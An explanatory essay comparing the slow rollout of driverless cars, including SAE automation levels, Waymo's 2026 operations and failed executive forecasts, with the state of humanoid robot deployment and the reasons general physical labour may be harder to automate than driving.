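# From self-driving cars to humanoid workers: how much harder is general labour to automate than driving?

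## What level 5 driving and general humanoid labour mean, and where both stand

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base, and many companies now hope to sell them as workers. The closest precedent is the self-driving car, which also has to perceive the physical world and act in it without a person at the controls. Companies showed impressive prototypes of these cars in the mid-2010s. A decade later, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in some cities, but nobody can buy a car that drives itself everywhere. Forecasters disagree about what this slow arrival implies for humanoid workers. Some reason that driving is one well-structured task, so replacing human labour in general must take far longer. Others think the comparison is misleading, because robots start from better AI than cars had and can make mistakes that would be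 unacceptable in a car. Part of the disagreement comes from loose terms. "Self-driving" can mean a taxi that works in central Phoenix or a car that works anywhere, and "humanoid worker" has an even wider range of meanings.

### The levels of driving automation

Driving automation is usually described using the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. At level 0 the person does all the driving. A level 1 system helps with either steering or speed and a level 2 system with both, while the person watches the road throughout. At level 3 the system does all the driving for a stretch but may call on the person to take over. At level 4 nobody needs to stand ready, but the system works only within an operating domain, meaning set limits of place, road type, weather or time of day (SAE's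 term is operational design domain). Level 5 has no such limits. An older SAE wording, reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, requires a level 5 system to handle "all roadway and environmental conditions that can be managed by a human driver". By this standard, a level 5 car may turn back from a flooded road if a competent human driver would.

Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the levels apply to features rather than whole vehicles, so one car may offer level 2 on some roads and level 4 on others. The levels also specify who is supposed to be driving, but not how well the car is driven. Level 4 is very broad, since both a shuttle that circles a single car park with nobody at the wheel and a taxi that covers much of Los Angeles can qualify. All the growth of robotaxis (taxis with no human driver on board) has been within level 4, as companies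 widened their operating domains.

A winter trip shows the difference between level 4 and level 5. Suppose someone in San Francisco wants to reach a cabin near Lake Tahoe, nearly 200 miles away in the mountains, on a January evening after heavy snow. A robotaxi from Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, could handle the first few miles of city streets. The normal route then joins a freeway, and in November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. After that, the route crosses a mountain pass. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which sets out the limits California has approved, allows driverless operation in rain and fog but not when snow or ice is widespread on the road. The cabin is also far outside the area where Waymo carries passengers, so the company would not offer the ride. If a car did meet conditions beyond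 its limits, its software should bring it to a "minimal risk condition", which generally means stopping in a safe place. Many ordinary drivers make this trip with snow chains every winter weekend, and a level 5 car would have to make it too, with nobody in the front seat.

### Three targets for humanoid robots

Humanoid robots have no agreed scale of this kind, and people use the same words for three goals that differ enormously in difficulty.

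A *useful humanoid* is worth its cost in at least one job. A robot that only moves plastic crates between a shelf and a conveyor belt would qualify if it saved the warehouse money. This target resembles level 4 driving, which includes cars that can drive themselves only within a small domain.

A *general-purpose humanoid* can do most ordinary physical tasks in places it has not seen before, without special training for each one. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* contrasts such machines, familiar from *Star Wars*, with the robots that engineers now build for a single job in clearly bounded spaces. The general-purpose humanoid is the natural counterpart of the level 5 car, which can drive without limits on place or weather. It has to work without those limits too, but on many tasks instead of one.

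*Full automation of labour* is the point at which machines can do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people. Neither of the other targets implies it. A humanoid that could clean any hotel room and stock any shelf might still be bad at dentistry or roofing. Much work also needs no body. Accountants, programmers and lawyers work mainly at desks, and software could replace them without robots. "Replacing human work" includes those jobs, but the main concern here is physical labour, because the comparison is with driving, which is a physical skill.

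People who mix up these targets can end up arguing when they don't disagree. For example, one person may expect humanoids to earn back their cost in warehouses by 2028 while another doubts that machines will do every job by 2050, and both could be right.

### From sensor data to action

A driving system senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and, on Waymo's cars, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Many times a second, the software locates the road, other vehicles and pedestrians, estimates where the vehicles and pedestrians will go over the next few seconds, chooses a path and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. Some developers train one neural network to do all of this, and others keep separate stages. Either way, the output is just a direction and a speed, and the car has to avoid touching anything. A robot foundation model, a large neural network trained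 on many tasks, takes in camera images, the current position of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "fold the towel". It outputs the next short run of movements for the arms and hands, the robot carries them out, and the cycle repeats with new images. Unlike a car, the robot has to touch objects to do its job, and touching them changes them. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) notes that a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all respond differently when a hand lifts them. This makes manipulation, the grasping and moving of objects, harder to predict than a dance routine, in which the floor doesn't change.

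None of this happens in teleoperation, where a person steers the robot from a distance. A video rarely shows whether the robot or a hidden operator chose the movements. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event, but according to Understanding AI it was pretty clear that people were controlling them remotely. The robots had the hardware to tend a bar but lacked software that could do it. Companies also record teleoperation sessions as training examples, and a remote worker can do a paid job through the robot's hands. Remote assistance is a weaker form of help, in which a distant person gives advice or permission while the machine controls its own movements. For example, Waymo's staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) describes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

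### Robotaxis at the end of 2026

Nobody sells or operates a level 5 car. Every driverless taxi service is level 4, and Waymo's is by far the largest in the United States. Counts of its cities go out of date within weeks. Understanding AI counted 11 in September. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) gives 15 by 3 November, and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report, also gives 15 markets. Waymo itself gave 13 operating areas in mid-November, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The counts may differ because some treat neighbouring cities as one area. A city may also have service before everyone can use it. Waymo opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with its app only on 14 October, after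 months of more restricted service (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report from unnamed insiders that the company wants 8,000 by the end of December. Paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week earlier this year, according to UA.News.

Waymo's business is substantial, but it operates only within set boundaries. The service covers 24 square miles in Las Vegas and more than 210 in Los Angeles, where passengers cannot take a Waymo to or from the main airport. Waymo calls its technology "highly transferable" to new places, but it still completes a validation process in every new area before running cars there without drivers. It is now preparing a service in Toronto and hopes to carry its first riders there in 2028.

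An operating domain can also shrink. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). This was its second freeway suspension of the year, after a voluntary one that lasted from May to July (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Rides on city streets continue, and the California ban will last until Waymo satisfies the department that it has fixed the fault.

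Waymo's American rivals are well behind. In the summer of 2026, Brooks wrote that Amazon's Zoox served a much smaller part of San Francisco than Waymo and was "still not really available to the public". He also wrote that Tesla's robotaxis all had a person in the car or in a second car following behind. Brooks keeps a public score of his own sceptical predictions, so he has some interest in judging these services strictly, and both companies have expanded since. But a taxi with a safety driver in the front seat is not yet driverless by any definition. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide had driverless taxis running in parts of several large cities by 2025, also within approved zones.

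### Humanoids at the end of 2026

Most of the humanoid robots installed so far are not doing work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Zhou puts the number working in the low thousands and says that buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. An industry insider's guess is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with a finding by the research firm Counterpoint, reported in the Hindustan Times, that more than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research.

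Agility Robotics has perhaps the longest commercial record in the field. Its humanoid, Digit, carries plastic crates in warehouses, inside a safety enclosure that separates it from people. The company joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. Its filing shows revenue of $174,362 for the first six months of the year, none of it from robot sales, as Nexithon Technologies reports. Nine facilities have committed to Digit, but Agility's flagship customer has only three of the robots, and customers have confirmed only one deployment. A single related party has ordered 1,000 robots for $300 million, with delivery expected to start in 2027.

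ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of car wheel bearings, offers better figures on the work itself. About 15 Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics load parts there. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that they handled 60,000 parts and ran for around 1,000 hours in their first year, with a success rate above 98%. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. At the robots' pace, 60,000 parts take some 600 hours to load, so the 1,000 hours look like the total for the whole group. One skilled worker could load the same parts in 250 hours, or about six weeks. The robots are doing real production work, but very little of it. Neither their results nor Digit's yet show convincingly that humanoids have reached even the first target, which is to earn their cost.

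The logistics company GXO may take up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids from the robot maker Apptronik over four years if tests go well, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Waymo's remote staff help robotaxis during a journey, but much of the human effort behind factory and warehouse humanoids comes before the shift, when engineers pick a suitable task and train the robot for it. At ZhaoFeng, the robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. In a Chinese pharmacy warehouse that the writer for Understanding AI visited in May, a Galbot robot took around 40 seconds to move each box from shelf to chute, though Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast. Every new product required more training, but only for five minutes. Almost all current deployments follow this pattern. Companies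 look for a task that varies too much for conventional automation but little enough for the robot to handle. A large share of these tasks involve picking up and placing fairly rigid objects, turning packages, packing boxes or folding clothes.

Homes are the harder test because nobody can prepare them in advance. Figure, a Californian humanoid company, tried its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, on chores such as making beds and folding towels. By Figure's own measurement, they finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version of the model that had not learned from the company's recordings of human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). That is a large improvement, but households would not accept a cleaner that left nearly half the jobs unfinished. Tau Robotics already charges $60 an hour for a humanoid to visit and clean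 homes, and gathers training data from the visits, according to the Hindustan Times article. Another company, 1X, plans to place its legged robots with families by the end of the year, but will not accept households with young children into its test programme. Understanding AI expects the first home deployments to be small, with teleoperators doing much of the work in some of them.

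## What was forecast for self-driving cars and what happened

### From an autobahn to a taxi service

Cars drove themselves on motorways decades before anyone could pay for a driverless ride. In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced at a robotics conference in California that his vehicle had driven itself at 90 km/h on an autobahn outside Munich. Brooks, who was at the announcement, still called the demonstration "monumental" in 2019.

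The next big push came from DARPA, the research agency of the US military, which offered prizes for driverless races. In March 2004 the best entry covered less than eight miles of a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a desert course of similar length. In 2007 DARPA moved the race to the streets of a disused air base and added other traffic, and six teams finished. A Carnegie Mellon University team won, with Chris Urmson as its director of technology. The three races gave observers good reason to expect driverless cars soon.

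Google started its own project in 2009, and Urmson later led it. At first its cars drove mainly on highways, where a basic geometric picture of the road was enough, according to 9to5Google's *Self-driving car project head Chris Urmson on how the cars see*. City streets were harder because the car also had to predict what people would do. Other companies joined in the boom of about 2015 to 2018. In September 2016, Lyft was testing cars with General Motors in San Francisco and Phoenix, and Uber was starting to carry passengers around Pittsburgh (Krisher, *Exec*, 2016). All of these cars had a person ready to take over.

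Google's project became Waymo at the end of 2016. A year later it began testing some cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, and in October 2020 it opened driverless rides there to the general public. This was 11 years after the project began, 13 years after the last DARPA race and 33 years after Dickmanns's announcement.

Several of Waymo's rivals gave up. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber sold its self-driving division in December 2020 to Aurora, a start-up co-founded by Urmson. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, when Ford's chief executive said profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise got further. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, credits it with the first regular service in the downtown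 of a major American city, San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver's car hit a pedestrian there, and a Cruise taxi then dragged her along the road. Cruise was not entirely open about what happened. General Motors suspended the service that autumn and disbanded it in December 2024.

Waymo's growth came mostly after its rivals' troubles. Brooks reproduces an estimate that it had about 1,800 cars in five cities in August 2025, compared with roughly 4,000 in October 2026. By September it had reached 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Its business is concentrated in California. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state that month, or about 357,000 a week. If the national total was a little over 500,000 a week, California accounted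 for around 70% of it. Waymo's cars carried no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove there.

### The forecasts and their results

The best-known promises came from the people in charge of the work. In his TED talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, Urmson (2015) said that his oldest son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". This was a commitment rather than a forecast, but people remembered it as a date. The project's blog post *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (Waymo, 2015) described the goal as a vehicle that could take "anyone from point A to point B at the push of a button".

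In a press release in August 2016, Ford set a target of 2021 for a fully self-driving car (Ford, 2016). Lui (2017), in *Ford Wants Its Own Fully Self-Driving Car by 2021*, reports that Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, repeated the date in January 2017. He promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals that would drive itself "in a predefined area". Ford was therefore aiming at level 4 from the start. Zimmer, in *Lyft Co-Founder*, an essay from September 2016, went much further and expected driverless cars to provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. He also expected private car ownership to "all but end" in major American cities by 2025, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lyft president says car ownership will 'all but end' by 2025*. Carmakers at the time were saying that most consumers would start to buy autonomous cars in 2025.

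Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has forecast some form of automated driving every year since 2013. A few of his modest claims came true. For example, he said in October 2014 that Teslas would handle highways the following year, and Tesla released a supervised system for highways in October 2015. All his forecasts of full autonomy that have come due have failed. Tesla started running a few taxis without a supervisor inside in January 2026, and *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) describes signs in August that the whole Austin fleet was working this way. Musk made his newest claim at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 4 December 2026, where he said he would be "shocked" if the software did not work everywhere in the world in 2027, although regulators would have to approve its use (Rhein-Zeitung's *Musk* (2026)). Ehsan (2026) reports the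 claim under the title *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*.

Some people were sceptical. When Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020, Brooks publicly predicted zero. Kai-Fu Lee, who invests in Chinese AI companies, offered to eat the million cars if they appeared. Urmson had also become much more cautious by 2019. He told The Verge he expected small deployments within five years and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years.

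| Speaker, place and date | Claim | Due | Result by early December 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, TED talk, March 2015 | His son, then 11, would not need a driving licence | Autumn 2019 | Partly true: Waymo has offered accounts to teenagers in Phoenix since summer 2025 | Nearly 6 years, in some cities |
| Musk, interview with Fortune, December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Not true | – |
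| Ford, press release, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle" in commercial operation | 2021 | Not true of Ford; since August 2026 other firms have charged for rides in cars with no steering wheel | Nearly 5 years, by other firms and in small numbers |
| Zimmer, essay, September 2016 | Driverless cars will provide "the majority of Lyft rides" | September 2021 | Not true | – |
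| Zimmer, interview with Time, September 2016 | Car ownership will "all but end" in major US cities | About 2025 | Not true | – |
| Urmson, interview with SAE's magazine, March 2019 | "tens of thousands of these vehicles on the road" | 2024 | Not true by 2024; Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 | – |
| Musk, Tesla investor day, April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | First unsupervised taxis in January 2026; Texas had authorised 811 Teslas by October | 5 years for the first cars; the million has not come |
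| Urmson, interview with The Verge, April 2019 | Small deployments in five years, then spread "over the next 30 to 50 years" | 2024, then 2049 to 2069 | First part true; second part not yet due | None |
| Brooks, tweet, spring 2019 | Zero Tesla taxis without a safety driver | 31 December 2020 | True | None |
| Musk, conference speech, July 2020 | "basic functionality for level five autonomy" | End of 2020 | Not true | – |
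| Musk, Tesla earnings call, July 2025 | Autonomous ride-hailing for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | Not true | – |
| Musk, shareholder meeting, December 2026 | Self-driving software that works everywhere in the world | End of 2027 | Not yet due | – |

Counting Urmson's first claim as partly true is somewhat generous. UA.News lists eight cities where teenagers can hold Waymo accounts, and none is in California, where Google ran the project, so a 16-year-old in San Francisco still can't summon a Waymo with their own account. Urmson was more cautious in 2019, and his range of 30 to 50 years may turn out to be right, but his expectation of tens of thousands of cars within five years was far too high.

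The three late claims took between about two and four times as long as their speakers expected. Urmson expected four and a half years and Ford expected five, but both took ten. Musk expected 20 months, and it took nearly seven years. These ratios would be a poor general rule for correcting forecasts, because only a weaker version of each promise came true and because the calculation leaves out claims that are still unfulfilled, whose final delays are unknown. The typical delay for the full promises must be longer.

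### Brooks's 2018 predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, and he has scored them every year since. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. The main ones about driving are below, with his verdicts up to July 2026.

| Event | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | Correct; he says that even Cruise's service in 2023 was not truly driverless |
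| A freeway lane reserved for cars in driverless mode | Not before 2021 | Correct |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities, using cars that people drive at other times | Not before 2025 | Correct |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | Not before 2027, but by 2031 | First date correct; the later one is "in grave danger" |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
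| A driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in one major US city | Not before 2032 | Still open |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | Not before 2035 | Still open |

In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. For instance, he had expected a city to ban human drivers by 2031, but no city except perhaps Singapore has seriously considered it. He also says that Musk's hype misled him into expecting privately owned cars to operate as taxis when their owners weren't using them.

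Brooks's record is easier to achieve than it looks, because a prediction of "no earlier than 2021" is correct if the event happens at any time from 2021 on, or never happens. He could have been right about every such date while having little idea when driverless taxis would come. His predictions were still useful in 2018, when many executives were naming earlier dates, but they are better evidence against the executives' dates than for any particular timetable. Brooks has also kept a chart of 20 predictions by executives, mostly about driverless cars within a few years. By his count, 18 were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true even by then.

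The more serious objection is to what Brooks counts as driverless. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service by the start of 2025 "looks and feels like" the one he had ruled out until 2032. If it counts, he was wrong by about eight years. He leaves the prediction open because remote staff sometimes help the cars and because the cars still stop in fewer places than human drivers would. In July 2026 he relaxed the rule about remote staff for his 50-city prediction, saying the world had changed. This did not affect the result, as Waymo was nowhere near 50 cities. If he relaxed the rule for the 2032 prediction too, a prediction on course to be judged correct would become his worst miss. A looser definition might even make his first prediction wrong, since Waymo opened its Phoenix service a few months before 2021, though it covered suburbs and not the centre of a major city.

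Brooks argues that people in 2018 were promising cars that drove themselves, and that companies instead delivered cars that rely on human help. He describes three groups of people behind a Waymo taxi: customer agents, remote staff who can tell the car what to do, and gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. A taxi driver does all of this alone. The cars' reliance on people became obvious on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. According to the company, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests slowed the replies, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

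Brooks is right that remote staff matter, especially for the cost of the service. His claim that the service is "somewhat less" than level 4 is weaker, because SAE's 2021 definitions allow a remote person to advise a level 4 vehicle, provided the vehicle keeps doing the driving. He also says that people believe the cars need help every few miles, but this is hard to check because the companies don't publish a rate. On balance, he was right about private cars and about the spread to many cities, but too pessimistic about when passengers in one city could ride in a car with no staff on board.

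### Why the dates were wrong

A good demonstration is weak evidence that a product is ready. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. A car that made a dangerous error every 1,000 miles on average, 500 times as often, would still have about a 98% chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without one. A passenger could not tell from that ride that the car was far too dangerous to sell. In 2019 a reader of Brooks's blog offered him a ride on the Massachusetts Turnpike at 75 mph in a Tesla on Autopilot, to show him how far the technology had come. Brooks replied that he had followed it since 1987, and that good average performance did not include the edge cases that were delaying deployment.

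These edge cases make up the long tail, the many rare situations that together cause most of the remaining failures. Brooks met one outside his house in San Francisco in November 2025. A delivery truck was parked on his steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out from its lift, and an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards the car to make it back up, but it tried to pass twice more before turning round, probably with help from a remote worker. A human driver would have seen that the truck was not about to reverse down the hill and found another route.

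The long tail also makes early progress misleading. Suppose a company tests 100 cars for 100 miles a day each. A problem that occurs once every 1,000 miles will come up ten times a day, so engineers can study and fix it quickly. A problem that occurs once every 10 million miles will come up about once in three years. The company will therefore improve very fast in its first months and then seem to stall, even if its engineers are working just as hard. Someone who extends the early trend in a straight line will predict success much too soon. A larger fleet would meet rare problems more often, and 4,000 cars each driving 100 miles a day would meet the rarer problem every 25 days.

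Overlooking rare failures can't fully explain why the forecasts were wrong, because Musk understood that they mattered and still badly underestimated how long it would take to remove them. In May 2017 he pointed out that working 99.9% of the time was not enough, since nobody should sleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand. In the same answer he predicted that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years.

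The errors in the forecasts became harder to see as the meaning of "self-driving car" changed. Brooks recalls that the term originally suggested a family car that would take its owner anywhere, and that people now use it for taxis that operate within set limits. A company may have good commercial reasons to start with taxis, since staff can maintain them at a depot and the company can choose which streets they use. But it is a mistake to treat the taxis' success as the family car arriving late, because that car still doesn't exist.

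Tesla recently made the same move. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla now aims to let customers' cars drive without supervision in the second quarter of 2027, and only if they join the company's taxi fleet inside its existing zones. Those zones cover only parts of cities and mostly avoid highways, according to *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (UA.News, 2026). Tesla has also told some owners who paid for the self-driving package that their cars' computers can't support unsupervised driving, although Musk said in 2016 that all new Teslas had the necessary hardware.

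Companies also had strong incentives to name early dates. Driverless taxis need enormous amounts of capital before they earn anything, and investors are more likely to provide it for a product two years away than for one 15 years away. Tesla could sell its software to car owners partly because they hoped their cars would soon earn money as taxis. Companies faced few consequences for being wrong. When Tesla's investors sued over Musk's statements about self-driving, a judge accepted in 2024 that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism, and dismissed the case. Ehsan notes that Musk became more cautious within minutes of his latest promise, when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi.

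But much of the optimism was sincere. Ford and Volkswagen put billions of dollars into Argo, which they would hardly have done for publicity alone. Companies have more reason to publicise an early date than a late one, so incentives probably influenced which opinions people heard, but many engineers and executives did misjudge the problem.

### How much one late technology can tell

Self-driving cars became the standard warning about AI forecasts because they were late, so they can't show how often technologies are delayed. Someone arguing the opposite could choose the board game Go. A reader did so in reply to Brooks in 2019, pointing out that experts in 2014 had thought a machine was at least ten years from beating the best players, and that DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Brooks answered that this had no bearing on his argument, which used driving to forecast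 human-level AI. He reasoned that a machine with all human abilities could drive a car, so if full self-driving is 30 to 50 years away, human-level AI must be at least that far off. But this conclusion depends on the estimate for driving being right, and the experts' estimate for Go was far too long.

Other forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest that included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters expected the best AI system to solve about 13% of the problems by mid-2022, but it solved about 50%.

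Physical technologies, like software, can arrive faster than forecast. The International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for years. Brooks says that he did not foresee the rise of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. The cumulative total grew by about 38% a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology. Convenient driverless taxis arrived later than their promoters forecast but, at least under the looser definition, earlier than the 2032 date given by Brooks, a leading sceptic.

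The 18 failed predictions on Brooks's chart are weaker evidence than 18 independent failures would be, and are closer to one large mistake. Urmson, Fields, Zimmer and Musk were looking at the same demonstrations in the same few years, and each knew what the others were promising. If one of them was wrong about the long tail of rare driving situations, the others were likely to be wrong in the same way.

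A forecaster can check whether the causes of the delay in self-driving cars also apply to robots, but can't predict a date for robots from the length of that delay. Some causes clearly do apply: robot companies also show short demonstrations, need investors and use terms such as "humanoid worker" loosely, so their dates deserve the same suspicion. The effect of the long tail of rare cases depends on the job. When something unusual happens, a robot that moves crates behind a fence will mostly just drop a crate, so its owner can start earning money long before engineers have dealt with every rare case. The history of driving is a poor guide to when that robot will pay for itself, but a much better guide to a robot that must work safely around children in any home.

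## The case that general labour is much harder than driving

In a 2026 essay, Matthias Plappert, a machine learning researcher who had worked on OpenAI's robot hand, wrote that humanoids are like self-driving cars "but actually much harder". He concedes some points to people who expect robot workers soon, but names five advantages that self-driving car developers had and robot developers lack: mature hardware, regulated roads, a single task, a product that people would buy even without autonomy, and free driving data. Other roboticists add that hands are harder to control than wheels. Another argument is that driving is itself human work, so machines can't take over all human work before they can drive anywhere.

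### The advantages that cars had

Self-driving car companies could start with an ordinary car and add sensors and a computer. Carmakers had already spent a century learning to make steering, brakes and engines that work for years in heat and rain. Humanoid companies have to develop the machine and its software together. Unitree's G1 is one of the most common humanoids. A year or two ago, it could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it overheated, and then needed at least half an hour to cool, according to an analyst quoted by Understanding AI. Unitree has since improved the design, and operators now get five to 15 minutes of work followed by ten minutes of rest. Even at the top of that range, the robot would work for less than five hours of an eight-hour shift.

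Unitree builds its robots cheaply, so other makers may have less trouble with heat, but they find other faults. In a few of Agility's robots, a circuit board in the leg flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable and the robot fell over. A short test would have missed this fault. Wheels avoid some of these problems. Steve Newman (2026) notes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a wheeled robot can carry more weight than a legged one and is less likely to fall, but can't climb stairs, step over clutter or angle itself to reach into a cupboard. Those limits matter much more in a home than in a warehouse.

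Roads are unusually orderly. Lanes, signs and traffic lights look much the same across a country, and all drivers must pass a test and follow the same rules. Homes lack this order. Ohio State University's *Why household robot servants are so hard to build* explains that on an assembly line, engineers can programme a robot's movements in advance or mark objects with QR codes, whereas a home robot must first find an item left in a random place. Scientific American concludes that humanoids have "a harder job than cars" because homes, outdoor spaces and construction sites vary far more than highways. That comparison leaves out city streets, which self-driving cars also had to master. Homes probably vary more than city streets too, although home robots don't have to deal with oncoming traffic.

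Driving involves many skills, from merging to reading a police officer's hand signals, but they all serve the single goal of arriving legally and without a crash. Manual work has thousands of goals. Newman's examples include cooking a meal, plumbing a bathroom and repairing an engine, and each has its own surprises, such as rotten food or a stuck bolt. A robotaxi gets most of the context it needs when its passenger enters an address, but a robot doing manual work also needs to know about the people it works for. A carer in a nursing home, for example, has to judge whether a resident's uneven step is normal or a sign that they are about to stumble.

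A narrow robot can avoid most of this variety, but much of the investment in humanoids depends on their being general. Brooks says that venture capitalists have asked why his robotics company should grow when "everyone knows" that humanoids will take over most human jobs in two years. He argues that this hope requires robots to manipulate objects as well as people do, just as the public now expects robotaxis to drive in cities as well as people do. Brooks competes with humanoid companies for money, but his point follows from what they promise. If a humanoid is to take over an existing job in an unchanged workplace, it has to do what the previous worker did. How much harder this makes the problem depends on whether learning one task helps a robot with the next.

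Plappert's other two contrasts are closely connected. People will buy a car they have to drive themselves, so Tesla could sell cars long before its software could drive without supervision. Its customers paid for the cars and drove them, while Tesla collected data to train its next system. A humanoid that can't work by itself has few buyers, and a company that hires a teleoperator for it has to pay for both a worker and a robot. Robot companies therefore face a circular problem, because they need data to make a robot useful, useful robots to get customers, and customers to get data cheaply.

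Robot companies can partly escape this circle. Tau Robotics, for example, gathers data during cleaning visits that its customers pay for. Free data may also be less valuable than it seems. Waymo had to buy its own test cars and pay people to sit in them, yet it is far ahead of Tesla in driverless taxis. A robot company with enough money could do the same, though it would have to collect examples of many tasks instead of one.

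### Steering and speed compared with dozens of joints

Software must output more numbers to control a robot arm than a car, and their effects are harder to predict. *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (2024) describes experiments with simple models of both. Three numbers describe the state of the car-like robot, two for its position and one for its heading. It moves at a constant speed, so the software controls only how fast it turns. A real car also needs control of speed, which makes two outputs. The arm's state takes 20 numbers, some of which describe the object that the person wants. The arm has seven controls, of which three move the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens and closes it.

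A humanoid with proper hands is much more complicated than this arm. *Into My Arms* (2026), which is about teaching robots to carry objects and people, compares machines by their degrees of freedom, the independent ways they can move. Drones and four-legged robots have six to 12, while humanoids built for manipulation often have 30 or more. A human hand alone has about two dozen, according to Newman. If every control had just ten settings, a car with two controls would have 100 possible commands at each moment, an arm with seven would have 10 million, and a humanoid with 30 would have a one followed by 30 zeros. The choices also accumulate over time. One task in *Into My Arms* is lifting a person from a bed into a wheelchair. Fifty numbers describe the positions of the robot and the person, and the controller acts 30 times a second, so a 20-second lift involves 30,000 numbers.

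The larger difference is that general labour involves contact with objects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey of robots that learn by trial and error, defines manipulation as control of the environment "through selective contact". A car has to avoid contact, so its software can allow for uncertainty by leaving more space. If it can't reliably predict where a cyclist will go, it can slow down and pass a metre further away. A robot picking up a glass has to touch it, even if it can't reliably estimate how slippery the glass is.

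Contact also makes small errors matter more. On a dry road, a slightly wrong steering angle produces a slightly wrong path, which the car can correct a moment later. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) explains that the physics of manipulation changes abruptly whenever the robot makes or breaks contact. When a robot reaches for a full glass, an error of a few millimetres has no effect on the glass until the fingers touch it. Then the same error can make the hand knock the glass over instead of gripping it. The glass also gives the robot more to keep track of but no new controls, because the robot can move the glass only by first getting its hand into the right place.

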